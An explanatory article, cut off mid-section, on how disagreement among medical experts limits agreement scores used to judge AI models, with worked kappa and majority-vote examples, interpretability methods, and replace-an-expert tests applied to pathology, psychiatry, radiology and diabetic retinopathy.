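# Checking a model's concepts against expert concepts when the experts disagree

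## What it means to check a model against expert concepts

Researchers often judge an AI model by comparing its output with the judgement of experts. In medicine, this usually produces an agreement score, which is the share of images, slides or patients on which the model and a doctor, or a panel of doctors, give the same answer. Related research looks inside the model for the features that experts use, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray. Both methods treat expert judgement as the standard, but experts often disagree with one another, and on some tasks models now outperform them.

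Experts can disagree about which diagnosis fits a single biopsy slide. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 US pathologists to sort breast biopsies into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Of the 27 who read case 107, nine called it benign, thirteen called it atypia and five called it DCIS. The nine found nothing of concern on a slide where the five found a lesion that can lead to surgery, radiation or hormonal therapy. A panel of three specialists had settled on atypia, so the study counts the other fourteen readings as wrong.

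Mercan, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, built a program that sorts regions of digital scans from the same set of 240 biopsies, and scored it against the consensus of three specialists. If a program of this kind labels case 107 atypia, it matches the panel and 13 of the 27 pathologists. If it labels the case DCIS, it is marked wrong, even though five of the pathologists chose the same label. We can't conclude much about the program from either result until we know why the pathologists split and whether the panel was right.

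### Agreeing on the answer and agreeing on the features

An expert concept is a category or feature that trained people use to judge a case. A model concept is a pattern inside a model, or in its outputs, that appears to play the role of an expert concept. Researchers have to infer this role from tests because they can't observe it directly.

Expert concepts include both answers and the features experts use to reach them. A radiologist grades the severity of knee arthritis by looking at features such as the width of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. A model can match the grade without using any of these features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how badly this can fail, using photographs of birds. They cut each bird out of its picture and pasted it onto a new background, giving each species its own type of scene during training, and then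 shuffled the scenes for the test. An ordinary network got the species wrong in 63% of the test pictures, compared with about 17% on the original photographs. It had learned to use the background as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on what is being judged. If the test pictures had kept the training backgrounds, a high agreement score would have hidden this. Networks that had to identify the species through attributes such as wing colour did better, but still got about half of the pictures wrong.

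Pathologists, too, may give a prostate cancer the same grade but disagree about which features they see in it.

### Three ways of comparing concepts

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts from example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with a set of random pictures, and run both sets through a network that has finished its training. At a chosen layer each picture produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its dividing plane is the concept activation vector, *v*. For a picture *x* of a zebra, one can then compute how the network's score for "zebra", *h*, would change if the activations *f*(*x*) moved a little way along *v*:

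*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The team also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. It also tended to grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor the team consulted wanted it to give those aneurysms less weight. This was reasonable, because using a sign of a higher grade was consistent with the over-grading. But the evidence of over-grading also came from doctors' grades.

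A concept bottleneck model has the experts' features built into it. One part of the network, *g*, turns the image *x* into a list of concept values, and another part, *f*, computes the answer, *f*(*g*(*x*)), from those values alone. The knee model of Koh and colleagues predicts ten features that radiologists assess and derives the severity grade from them. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that value and see how the grade changes. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten values with the radiologist's reduced the model's typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. This works only while the model's "bone spur" means the same thing as the radiologist's. When the team trained a version with far more weight on the grade than on the features, putting in the radiologist's values made its grades slightly worse.

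The "true" values in that experiment came mostly from a single radiologist. The bird annotations were noisy, so the team used a majority rule. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. Either way, any disagreement among the people who supplied the concepts was gone before training began.

A sparse autoencoder starts from the model's internal activity and needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a separate network that represents this activity using a few active features out of many, and it is trained to reconstruct the original activity from those few. The one in *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that process both images and text, has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 77 are active at a time. People, or another model, then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable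 Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports features that can be described in words, even in image models trained without labels.

Naming the features is the weak point. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, extracted 16,384 features from MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. A general-purpose language model, which saw only text and no X-rays, described nearly all of them from examples, then used each description to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) predicted this well, and 7,500 (46%) scored below chance. Among the features with good descriptions, one responded to the placement or removal of chest tubes, one to a twisted or calcified aorta, and one to the use of the word "however" in a report. *MedSAE* (2025),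 which used a medical model to name features, concludes that validation by medical experts is still necessary. Even if a description accurately predicts when a feature is active, a radiologist might apply the same term to different cases.

All of these methods therefore rely on expert judgement. Experts choose the example images for TCAV, label the training data for a bottleneck model, or name an autoencoder's features. If two experts would do this differently, the comparison can give different results.

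### Kappa

Raw agreement flatters graders when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who call almost everything healthy will agree on almost everything, whatever their skill. Kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

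Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Cohen's version of the statistic is for two raters and Fleiss's is for several.

Suppose two graders each call 10 of 100 images diseased, but only 5 images are on both lists. Each grader called the other's remaining 5 healthy, and both called 85 healthy. Raw agreement is 90%. By chance, they would both say "diseased" on 0.1 × 0.1 of the images and "healthy" on 0.9 × 0.9, a total of 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

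Now suppose half the images are diseased. Each grader calls 50 images diseased, and they agree on 45 of those, so raw agreement is 90% again. Chance agreement falls to 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8.

Both figures are correct. When disease was rare, the graders agreed on only 5 of the 15 images that either of them had called diseased; when it was common, they agreed on 45 of 55. Unlike raw agreement, kappa reflects this difference. But this also makes a kappa from a screening programme, where few people have the disease, hard to compare with one from a specialist clinic, where many do. A kappa reported without the underlying counts is hard to interpret at all.

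The same arithmetic applies to real data. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort the criteria for grading medical answers into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so Fleiss's kappa was only 0.43.

### How far experts agree

Psychiatry has some of the most carefully collected figures, because its diagnoses depend largely on interviews. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients, using draft criteria for the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. In the trials, a kappa below 0.20 counted as unacceptable, 0.20 to 0.39 as questionable, 0.40 to 0.59 as good, 0.60 to 0.79 as very good and anything higher as excellent. On that scale,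 agreement between the two imaginary graders goes from good to excellent when the mix of images changes. The table lists two of the psychiatric results alongside the breast-biopsy figures and one for radiology.

| Judgement | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsy, all categories | 115 pathologists against a panel of three | 75.3% concordance | Elmore and colleagues |
| Breast biopsy, atypia only | the same | 48% concordance | Elmore and colleagues |
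| Post-traumatic stress disorder | two clinicians, same patient | κ = 0.67 | *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* |
| Major depression in adults | two clinicians, same patient | κ = 0.28 | *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* |
| Radiology, across specialties | disagreement rate | about 30–40% | Borgohain and Mariathas, citing earlier work |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the professions. The radiology figure is second-hand and combines many kinds of reading. The biopsy figures come from a test that Elmore and colleagues deliberately filled with hard cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test, compared with 4 to 10% of biopsies in practice. Each pathologist saw one slide per case and could not order further stains or ask for a second opinion. On invasive cancer, where the stakes are highest, 96% of readings matched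 the panel. The overall 75.3% is therefore a poor guide to how often patients get a wrong diagnosis. The 48% for atypia is harder to attribute to the test's design, because even the three panel members, reading alone, had matched their eventual verdict on only 80% of atypia readings.

In the psychiatric trials, the kappa for major depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four hospitals that tested it in adults. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients do not always tell the second interviewer what they told the first.

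### Three sources of disagreement

Sometimes experts disagree because some of them have made a mistake. In the biopsy study, one slide contained a tiny focus of invasive cancer, and two of the three panel members missed it when they read the slide independently. The panel confirmed the cancer when it met, but a majority vote on the independent readings would have missed it.

Sometimes the evidence does not settle the answer. If a slide is of poor quality or holds too little tissue, two careful pathologists can reach different answers without either making a mistake. Discussing the case does not always resolve the disagreement. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten biopsies that went to 13 specialists after local review groups had failed to reach consensus about atypia.

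Experts also sometimes apply different standards. The pathologists in the biopsy study were given no shared definitions and were asked to read as they would at work, so one may have required more abnormality than another before saying "atypia". In the psychiatric trials, a patient could meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder all at once. One clinician might record all four, while another decides that the first accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree only on the stress disorder, though neither has overlooked anything.

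Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, looked for these causes directly by analysing transcripts of 16 hours of meetings at which three breast pathologists discussed cases they had coded differently. Some differences were clerical, with a written diagnosis filed under the wrong heading. Others came from poor or limited specimens. Most of the differences due to the pathologists themselves were disagreements about whether a case met the criteria for a diagnosis, most often atypia. These disagreements are hard to classify because they can reflect either different standards or a slide that is truly borderline. The panel eventually agreed on a diagnosis for every case, including those with poor specimens, which suggests that experts can reach consensus without having enough evidence.

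The cause of a disagreement matters because each cause has a different remedy. A second look can catch a mistake. An unsettled case needs more evidence, or a soft label, which records the share of experts behind each answer instead of only the most common answer. When experts apply different standards, someone has to decide which standard to use, and examining the slide again cannot settle that. The nine-to-thirteen-to-five split on case 107 could come from any of these causes or a mixture of them.

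### The argument for certification

Certifying a model means giving sufficient grounds for relying on it over a stated range of cases. Users' trust does not provide those grounds, because people can trust a model that does not deserve it. Even so, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust is among the things studies of AI explanations measure most often. The case for certifying a model by its agreement with experts runs roughly as follows.

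1. On a sample of cases the model gives the experts' answers, and perhaps uses their features, most of the time.
2. The sample resembles the cases on which people will rely on the model.
3. The experts are a fit standard: what they agree on, or what their panel decides, is right often enough to build on. *(Under test.)*
4. The model is no better than the experts, so a case on which they differ is probably the model's error. *(Under test.)*
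5. Therefore the agreement score measures how reliable the model is, and a high enough score certifies it for cases of that kind.

The first two premises are matters of ordinary good practice, and people who test models know how to check them. The problems arise with the other two premises.

Low reliability counts against using experts as a standard more than high reliability counts in favor. If two clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, the diagnosis cannot pick out a group of patients with a common cause or a common response to treatment. But *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the example of fever, which anyone can assess reliably even though it does not identify a disease. Using a panel of experts does not solve this problem. Elmore and colleagues say that no evidence shows their three specialists to be better at predicting what happens to patients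 than the pathologists whose diagnoses they were used to judge. Their results barely changed when they set the reference diagnosis in other ways, but that does not show whether the specialists predict outcomes better.

In the biopsy case, the model seems at first sight to be better than the experts. Mercan and colleagues' program was right 85% of the time when telling DCIS from atypia, while the 87 pathologists who read the same cases were right 80% of the time. (The pathologists did better on the other two tasks, picking out invasive cancer and separating benign tissue from the rest.) But "right" here means in agreement with the three specialists. The program was trained on those specialists' labels and worked on regions they had already marked as diagnostic, while the pathologists had to search whole slides and had not been trained on how the panel separates the two diagnoses. The result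 may mean that the program classifies tissue better than a typical pathologist, or only that it imitates this panel better. Deciding between these would require an outcome check, a test against something other than expert opinion, such as which women later developed cancer.

If the model is better than the experts, agreement scores are misleading. A case counts against the model when it is right and the experts are wrong, and in its favour when both make the same mistake. Comparing the model with the experts cannot reveal these shared mistakes.

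This is why the question matters to scalable oversight, the search for methods of supervising AI on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge reliably unaided. A supervisor who marks every departure from human opinion as an error will train good answers out of the model, while one who always defers to the model will let real errors through. Kim and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that finding the concepts in a superhuman network might help people improve their own abilities. In their retinopathy example, a doctor instead wanted to correct the network, and its record of over-grading gave the doctor a reason to. Without such a record, a supervisor who finds an unfamiliar concept in a model cannot yet tell whether to correct the model or learn from it.

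## How expert disagreement limits what an agreement score can show

Suppose three experts judge the same yes-or-no cases, each of which has a correct answer. Each expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them then agree on 68% of cases, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If half the correct answers are "yes", their kappa is 0.36, which counts as questionable on the scale from the psychiatric trials.

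The majority is right more often than any one expert. All three experts are right on 51.2% of cases and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%.

A model that has learned to copy that majority scores 100% against it, despite being wrong on 10.4% of cases, while a model that is always right scores 89.6%. The score ranks the worse model higher, and nothing in the experts' answers shows this.

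The always-right model loses 10.4 points, 9.6 of them on cases where the experts split. The experts are unanimous on 52% of cases, and they are right on 98.5% of those. On the rest they split two to one, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the two majority votes, which leaves the evidence of a single expert.

Agreement with the majority also favors the experts who voted in it. A panel member matches the majority on 84% of cases, partly because the member's own vote helped form it, while a fourth expert with the same skill matches it on only 73.8%. Comparing a model with panel members therefore puts the model at a disadvantage. The fourth expert would also rank the two models correctly, agreeing with the model that is always right on 80% of cases and with the one that copies the majority on 73.8%. Scoring models against experts from outside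 the panel therefore solves the problem, as long as errors are independent.

### Shared errors

Real experts read the same textbooks and look at the same ambiguous images, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose they all misjudge the same one case in ten, perhaps because a harmless growth looks just like a cancer. On the remaining cases, each expert is right 88.9% of the time, independently of the other experts, so each is still right on 80% of cases overall.

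| | Independent errors | One case in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 68% | 82.2% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Majority of eleven is right | 98.8% | 90.0% |
| Unanimous verdict of three is right | 98.5% | 86.2% |

A large enough panel is almost always right if its experts err independently, but no panel can exceed 90% accuracy when the misleading cases are included, because every expert makes the same mistake on them. These shared mistakes also make the experts agree with one another much more, so kappa can be high even though no expert is more accurate and the majority is right less often.

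A third model gives the wrong answer that the misleading cases suggest and gets every other case right. It matches the panel of three on 96.9% of cases, while the always-right model matches the panel on 86.9%. Outside experts no longer help, because a fourth expert also agrees more often with the misled model (90% of cases) than with the always-right one (80%).

A model trained on experts' labels could easily end up like the misled one. Independent mistakes tend to average out over thousands of training cases, but if a mistake runs through all the labels, the model is trained to reproduce it. It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are without an outcome check, though a dermatology study discussed later looks for errors that experts and a model share.

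### Scores on contested cases

Researchers seldom know how often their experts are right, but they can count votes. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. The probability of giving the majority's answer is *p*_d, which they estimate from the share of experts who gave it. If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, *p*_d is 0.6. A further expert who behaves like the others should then match the majority at that same rate:

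E(accuracy) = *p*_d

On 100 cases with a *p*_d of 0.6, such an expert has about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. With a *p*_d of 0.9, the chance is 99%. Random guessing on yes-or-no cases scores about 50% either way, so the more contested the cases are, the harder it is to tell an expert from a guesser.

Many studies report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of a rater's "yes" answers that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's "yes" cases that the rater finds. If *m* is the share of cases that the reference counts as positive, the expected value is

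E(F1) = 2*m p*_d / (2*m p*_d + 1 − *p*_d)

When half the cases are positive and *p*_d is 0.9, this gives an F1 of 0.90. When only 1% are positive, it gives 0.15, even though the expert agrees with colleagues just as often. A low F1 on a rare disease may therefore be due almost entirely to the disease's rarity.

The formulas depend on the observed votes being close to the true *p*_d, and with few experts they may not be. In the three-expert example with independent errors, a unanimous vote gives an estimated *p*_d of 1, yet a fourth expert would match it only 79% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues accept that the estimate improves as more experts answer. They also say that a single adjudicator's label is one more opinion and should not count as certain.

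The team tested the approach on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists set the reference for 500 test images, answering separately for each of nine findings. Three other radiologists read the same images. The team also put the same questions to four general-purpose models, all of which now have successors: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1. On average, the three other radiologists matched the majority 63% of the time where the reference radiologists split three to two, and 95% of the time where all five agreed. Both figures are close to the predictions, so on these images five votes were a reasonable guide to how another radiologist would answer.

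The table gives F1 scores for two of the findings. Support devices are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Reference vote | Images | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support devices | 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
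| Enlarged heart | 4–1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | all | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

On the most contested images, the average gap in F1 between radiologists and models nearly disappears. For support devices, the models score slightly higher than the radiologists on these images, but 22 points lower on the images where the reference was unanimous. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 is within two points of the radiologists overall, which could pass for expert performance, but the gap on the unanimous images is 35 points. That 35-point gap is less reliable than it looks, because only six of the 162 unanimous images were positive. Measured by accuracy, the gap is seven points (98% against 91%). The result for support devices is much more reliable, because it is based on 345 unanimous images, nearly half of them positive.

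Contested images also muddle comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat Gemini 3 on them, while the unanimous images put Gemini 3 ahead.

The gap narrowed in the same way when the team reanalysed about 200,000 screening mammograms, but this is weaker evidence because no independent doctor had read those images. The team simulated one by drawing answers at random from the doctors who had set the reference, so the simulated doctor was certain to score 100% where those doctors agreed.

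Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases, the number of opinions per case and the share of positives at each level. For yes-or-no tasks, they would not judge a model solely on an overall score if that score is below 80%. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, similarly asks for confidence intervals and an analysis of where annotators disagree. The problem also arises outside medicine. Hardy's *All that Glitters* studied ratings of classroom teaching on which experts were very unreliable, and found that standard metrics could hide the quality of both the labels and the models.

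This advice is good, and it works well for exposing a model that fails on clear cases. It is much less useful when the model is better than the experts. On a three-to-two split, a model with real insight and a model that guesses may get similar scores, because the reference verdict is little better than a guess. Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong, as 13.8% of them were in the example with misleading cases.

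### Agreement as a ceiling

Researchers have long assumed that if experts agree with one another on only 68% of cases, no model can agree with them more often than that. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of marking noun phrases in text, measured six annotators against a standard and treated their scores, from 86 to 93, as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on their work. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers still often treat agreement between annotators as an upper bound for models.

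The three-expert example refutes the claim. If the experts' errors are independent, any two experts agree on 68% of cases, while the always-right model agrees with each expert on 80%. Agreement with the model is higher because only the expert can be wrong in that comparison, whereas either expert can be wrong when two are compared.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, show that a model can get past the supposed ceiling even when it learns from the annotators' own noisy labels. They simulated two annotators who see a number *x* for each case and answer "yes" with probability

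*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

When *x* is large, the annotators nearly always say yes, and when it is near zero, they say yes or no at random with equal probability. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) learned from the combined labels. Both annotators then labelled the same 100 test cases. Over 100 runs, the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58, while the model's F1 against them averaged 0.67. Kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between model and annotator. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other because it had learned to give the likelier answer for each *x* every time, while they sometimes gave the less likely one.

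Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, varied how consistent they were, hid some of the information they used from the model, and in some runs made the model's answers random. In 46 of the 54 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Different thresholds helped it, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It fell below human agreement mainly when it lacked important information and its answers were also random. Richie and colleagues think missing information is why models fell short of human agreement for so long, and why that agreement looked like a ceiling on model performance.

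The simulation also works if one person labels the same cases twice in place of the two annotators, so a person's consistency with themselves isn't a ceiling either. *Consistency is Key* found that annotators were not perfectly consistent when they repeated judgements on four language tasks.

Agreement among the annotators does predict the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 across the runs. Elangovan and colleagues build on this in their reply, pointing out that with a *p*_d of 0.6 and 100 cases, we should expect a score between 50% and 70%, so a model may beat a human in that range by luck. Luck could explain the result of a single test, but not an advantage that persists over 100 runs. They also go too far in applying their formula to any classifier, human or machine, because it describes a rater who varies as the experts do. A model that copies the majority scores 100% however divided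 the experts are.

The models in the simulation could still be wrong, because their scores measure agreement with the annotators. If both annotators had shared a bias, the models would have learned it.

### Estimating the truth and the raters' skill together

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each rater's reliability and the correct answers at the same time, from nothing but the raters' answers. Each rater *j* has a table of error rates, π, in which π_j(*k*, *l*) is the probability that the rater answers *l* when the truth is *k*. If *q*(*k*) is the share of cases whose true answer is *k*, then for any one case

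P(truth is *k*, given the answers) ∝ *q*(*k*) × π_1(*k*, *l*_1) × π_2(*k*, *l*_2) × …

where *l*_1, *l*_2 and so on are the answers that the raters gave.

The error rates and the true answers each have to be estimated from the other, so the method alternates between them. It starts from a rough guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote, and works out how often each rater departs from it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every case, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

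Suppose the method finds that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, and that yes and no are equally common. The strong rater says yes to a case and the other two say no. The weight for yes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and for no it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The method therefore overrules the majority and answers yes, with a probability of 89%. With three equally good experts, it changes no verdicts but attaches a confidence to each one. In the original example, the confidence is 98.5% for a unanimous vote and 80% for a split one.

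Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. The misleading cases violate this condition. If the always-right model joins the three experts as a fourth rater, and yes and no are equally common, the method estimates the experts' accuracy at about 90%, when it is really 80%, and the model's at about 87%, when it is really 100%. The method cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a correct answer, so it counts the experts' agreement as skill and the model's dissent as error.

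*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to rank AI systems. It also estimates each annotator's pattern of errors, but it gives a system partial credit based on the probability that its answer was correct, instead of settling on one label per item. In tests that included summaries, abuse detection and reviews of medical evidence, its rankings stayed consistent when the team swapped the human judges, while rankings by majority vote often flipped. This consistency is useful if each judge makes different errors, but a ranking can also stay the same because all the new judges share the old judges' mistake.

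Some questions may not have a single correct answer. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual effort to minimise disagreement among annotators assumes there is one. Two doctors grading written medical answers, for example, may prefer different answers to a patient's question for good reasons, and a model of rater error will then wrongly treat one preference as a mistake.

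### Could the model replace one of the experts?

Another approach is to check whether replacing an expert with a model would noticeably increase disagreement, without judging who is right. Radiologists already use this kind of test for new equipment and scanning methods. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* defines the individual equivalence index as the rate at which readers agree when they all use the standard scan, minus the rate at which they agree when one reader uses the new scan and another uses the standard one. If the difference is small enough, the two scans are interchangeable. The study recommends the index particularly when no reference standard is available.

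Researchers have adapted the idea to AI. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* compares AI and human measurements of the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, checking the disagreement between AI and humans against the disagreement among the humans. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* applies the idea to estimates of children's skeletal age by software and three doctors. Someone still has to decide how much extra disagreement is acceptable. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* used 3° for an angle measured on children's hip X-rays, a limit its authors chose by consensus.

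*Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, likewise uses a measure that compares a model's differences from human annotators with the annotators' differences from one another. The paper reports that its models exceeded even the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. On a measure like this, though, "better" means closer to the experts as a group. In the original three-expert example, the experts disagree with one another on 32% of cases. The always-right model disagrees with them on 20% and the copying model on 16%, so the copying model looks best.

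*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one annotator and checks, for each example, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. A tie counts as a success for both. The model beats the annotator if its success rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The test repeats this for every annotator, correcting for multiple comparisons, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

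Whether a model passes the test depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more, so the test is most lenient where human judgement is most valuable. When they varied ε for four models, every model failed on all but one of the ten datasets with an allowance below 0.05. With the recommended values, at least one of the six models in the main experiment passed on nine of the ten datasets, given a suitable prompt.

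One dataset contains judgements about the features of skin lesions. The models passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. This kind of test can check individual concepts as well as final answers. However, the annotators were undergraduates, so passing is weak evidence that a model identifies the features a dermatologist would.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the answers are categories, the best possible judge under their test is a model that reproduces the majority vote on every example. This model succeeds in 100% of the comparisons. In the original three-expert example, the always-right model succeeds in 99.2%, losing only where all three experts are wrong. When one case in ten misleads all the experts, its rate drops to 89.9%, below the 92.1% reached by the experts it competes with, so it would need the allowance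 to pass.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the requirement that the same people label every example. The test repeatedly draws a few human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the all-human panel. By default, it allows a 10% increase in disagreement. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt, and 47% passed when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

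A pass means less when the human annotators agree less with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once chance-corrected agreement among the humans fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. A model can also pass overall but match some of the annotators poorly. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed against the whole pool, but only one of them passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

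The best evidence that passing goes along with accuracy comes from a set of everyday photographs with known labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human. Eight of them passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the average human was right on 94% of these photographs, so there were few human mistakes for a model to share. Omar and colleagues say that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

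In the example with misleading cases, the experts agree with one another 82.2% of the time. If a model replaces one of them, its agreement with each of the others is 80% for the always-right model and 90% for the misled model. Given enough cases, both models would pass the AltRA-Test, but the always-right model would pass only narrowly and would score lower than the misled one.

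## Diabetic eye disease: what changes when disagreeing graders confer

A majority vote combines answers that experts give separately. Experts can also discuss the cases they disagree on, and research on diabetic retinopathy has measured how discussion changes their answers and how good a model appears to be. The disease damages small blood vessels in the retina and can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and graders check the photographs for signs of damage.

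### The severity scale

Many researchers use the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which a group of 31 retina specialists, epidemiologists and endocrinologists published in 2003 as a simpler version of an older research scale. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists the signs for each grade as follows.

| Grade | Name | Signs in the photograph |
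|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | none |
| 1 | Mild | microaneurysms (small bulges in blood vessels) |
| 2 | Moderate | microaneurysms with haemorrhages, and hard or soft exudates (pale patches) |
| 3 | Severe | many haemorrhages, beaded veins, and abnormal small vessels within the retina, known as IRMA |
| 4 | Proliferative | fragile new vessels |

Disease at grade 2 or above is usually called referable, because the patient should see a specialist. Whether a patient reaches that threshold can depend on a single red dot. The disease is mild if the dot is a microaneurysm and the only lesion, but moderate if the dot is a small haemorrhage.

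Graders often disagree on this scale. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies with kappas from 0.40 to 0.65. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2022) found less agreement among three Polish retina specialists who had little experience of grading from photographs. Each specialist's average kappa with the other two was between 0.31 and 0.40. The three gave the same grade to 385 of 670 eyes and three different grades to 28.

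Nearly all the eyes on which the three specialists agreed were healthy. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, only two got that grade from all three. When Grzybowski and colleagues reduced the question to whether the patient needed a referral, the specialists agreed on 309 of 335 patients, but most of those patients did not need one.

Training seems to help graders agree on severity, but they can still disagree about which cases are clear enough to grade. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues, 2019) compared an optometrist, a general ophthalmologist and a retina specialist who had all completed the same course. On the 65 cases that all three considered clear enough to grade, pairs of readers agreed on severity 87% of the time on average. Of all 100 cases, the retina specialist rejected 3% as ungradable,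 the optometrist 17% and the ophthalmologist 27%. Ten cases appeared twice, and the retina specialist gave the same severity both times for nine of them, the ophthalmologist for five.

### From three opinions to one

Krause and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested how much the reference standard depends on how graders resolve disagreements. Three retina specialists first independently graded 1,813 photographs from a screening network. They then discussed each photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed on a grade.

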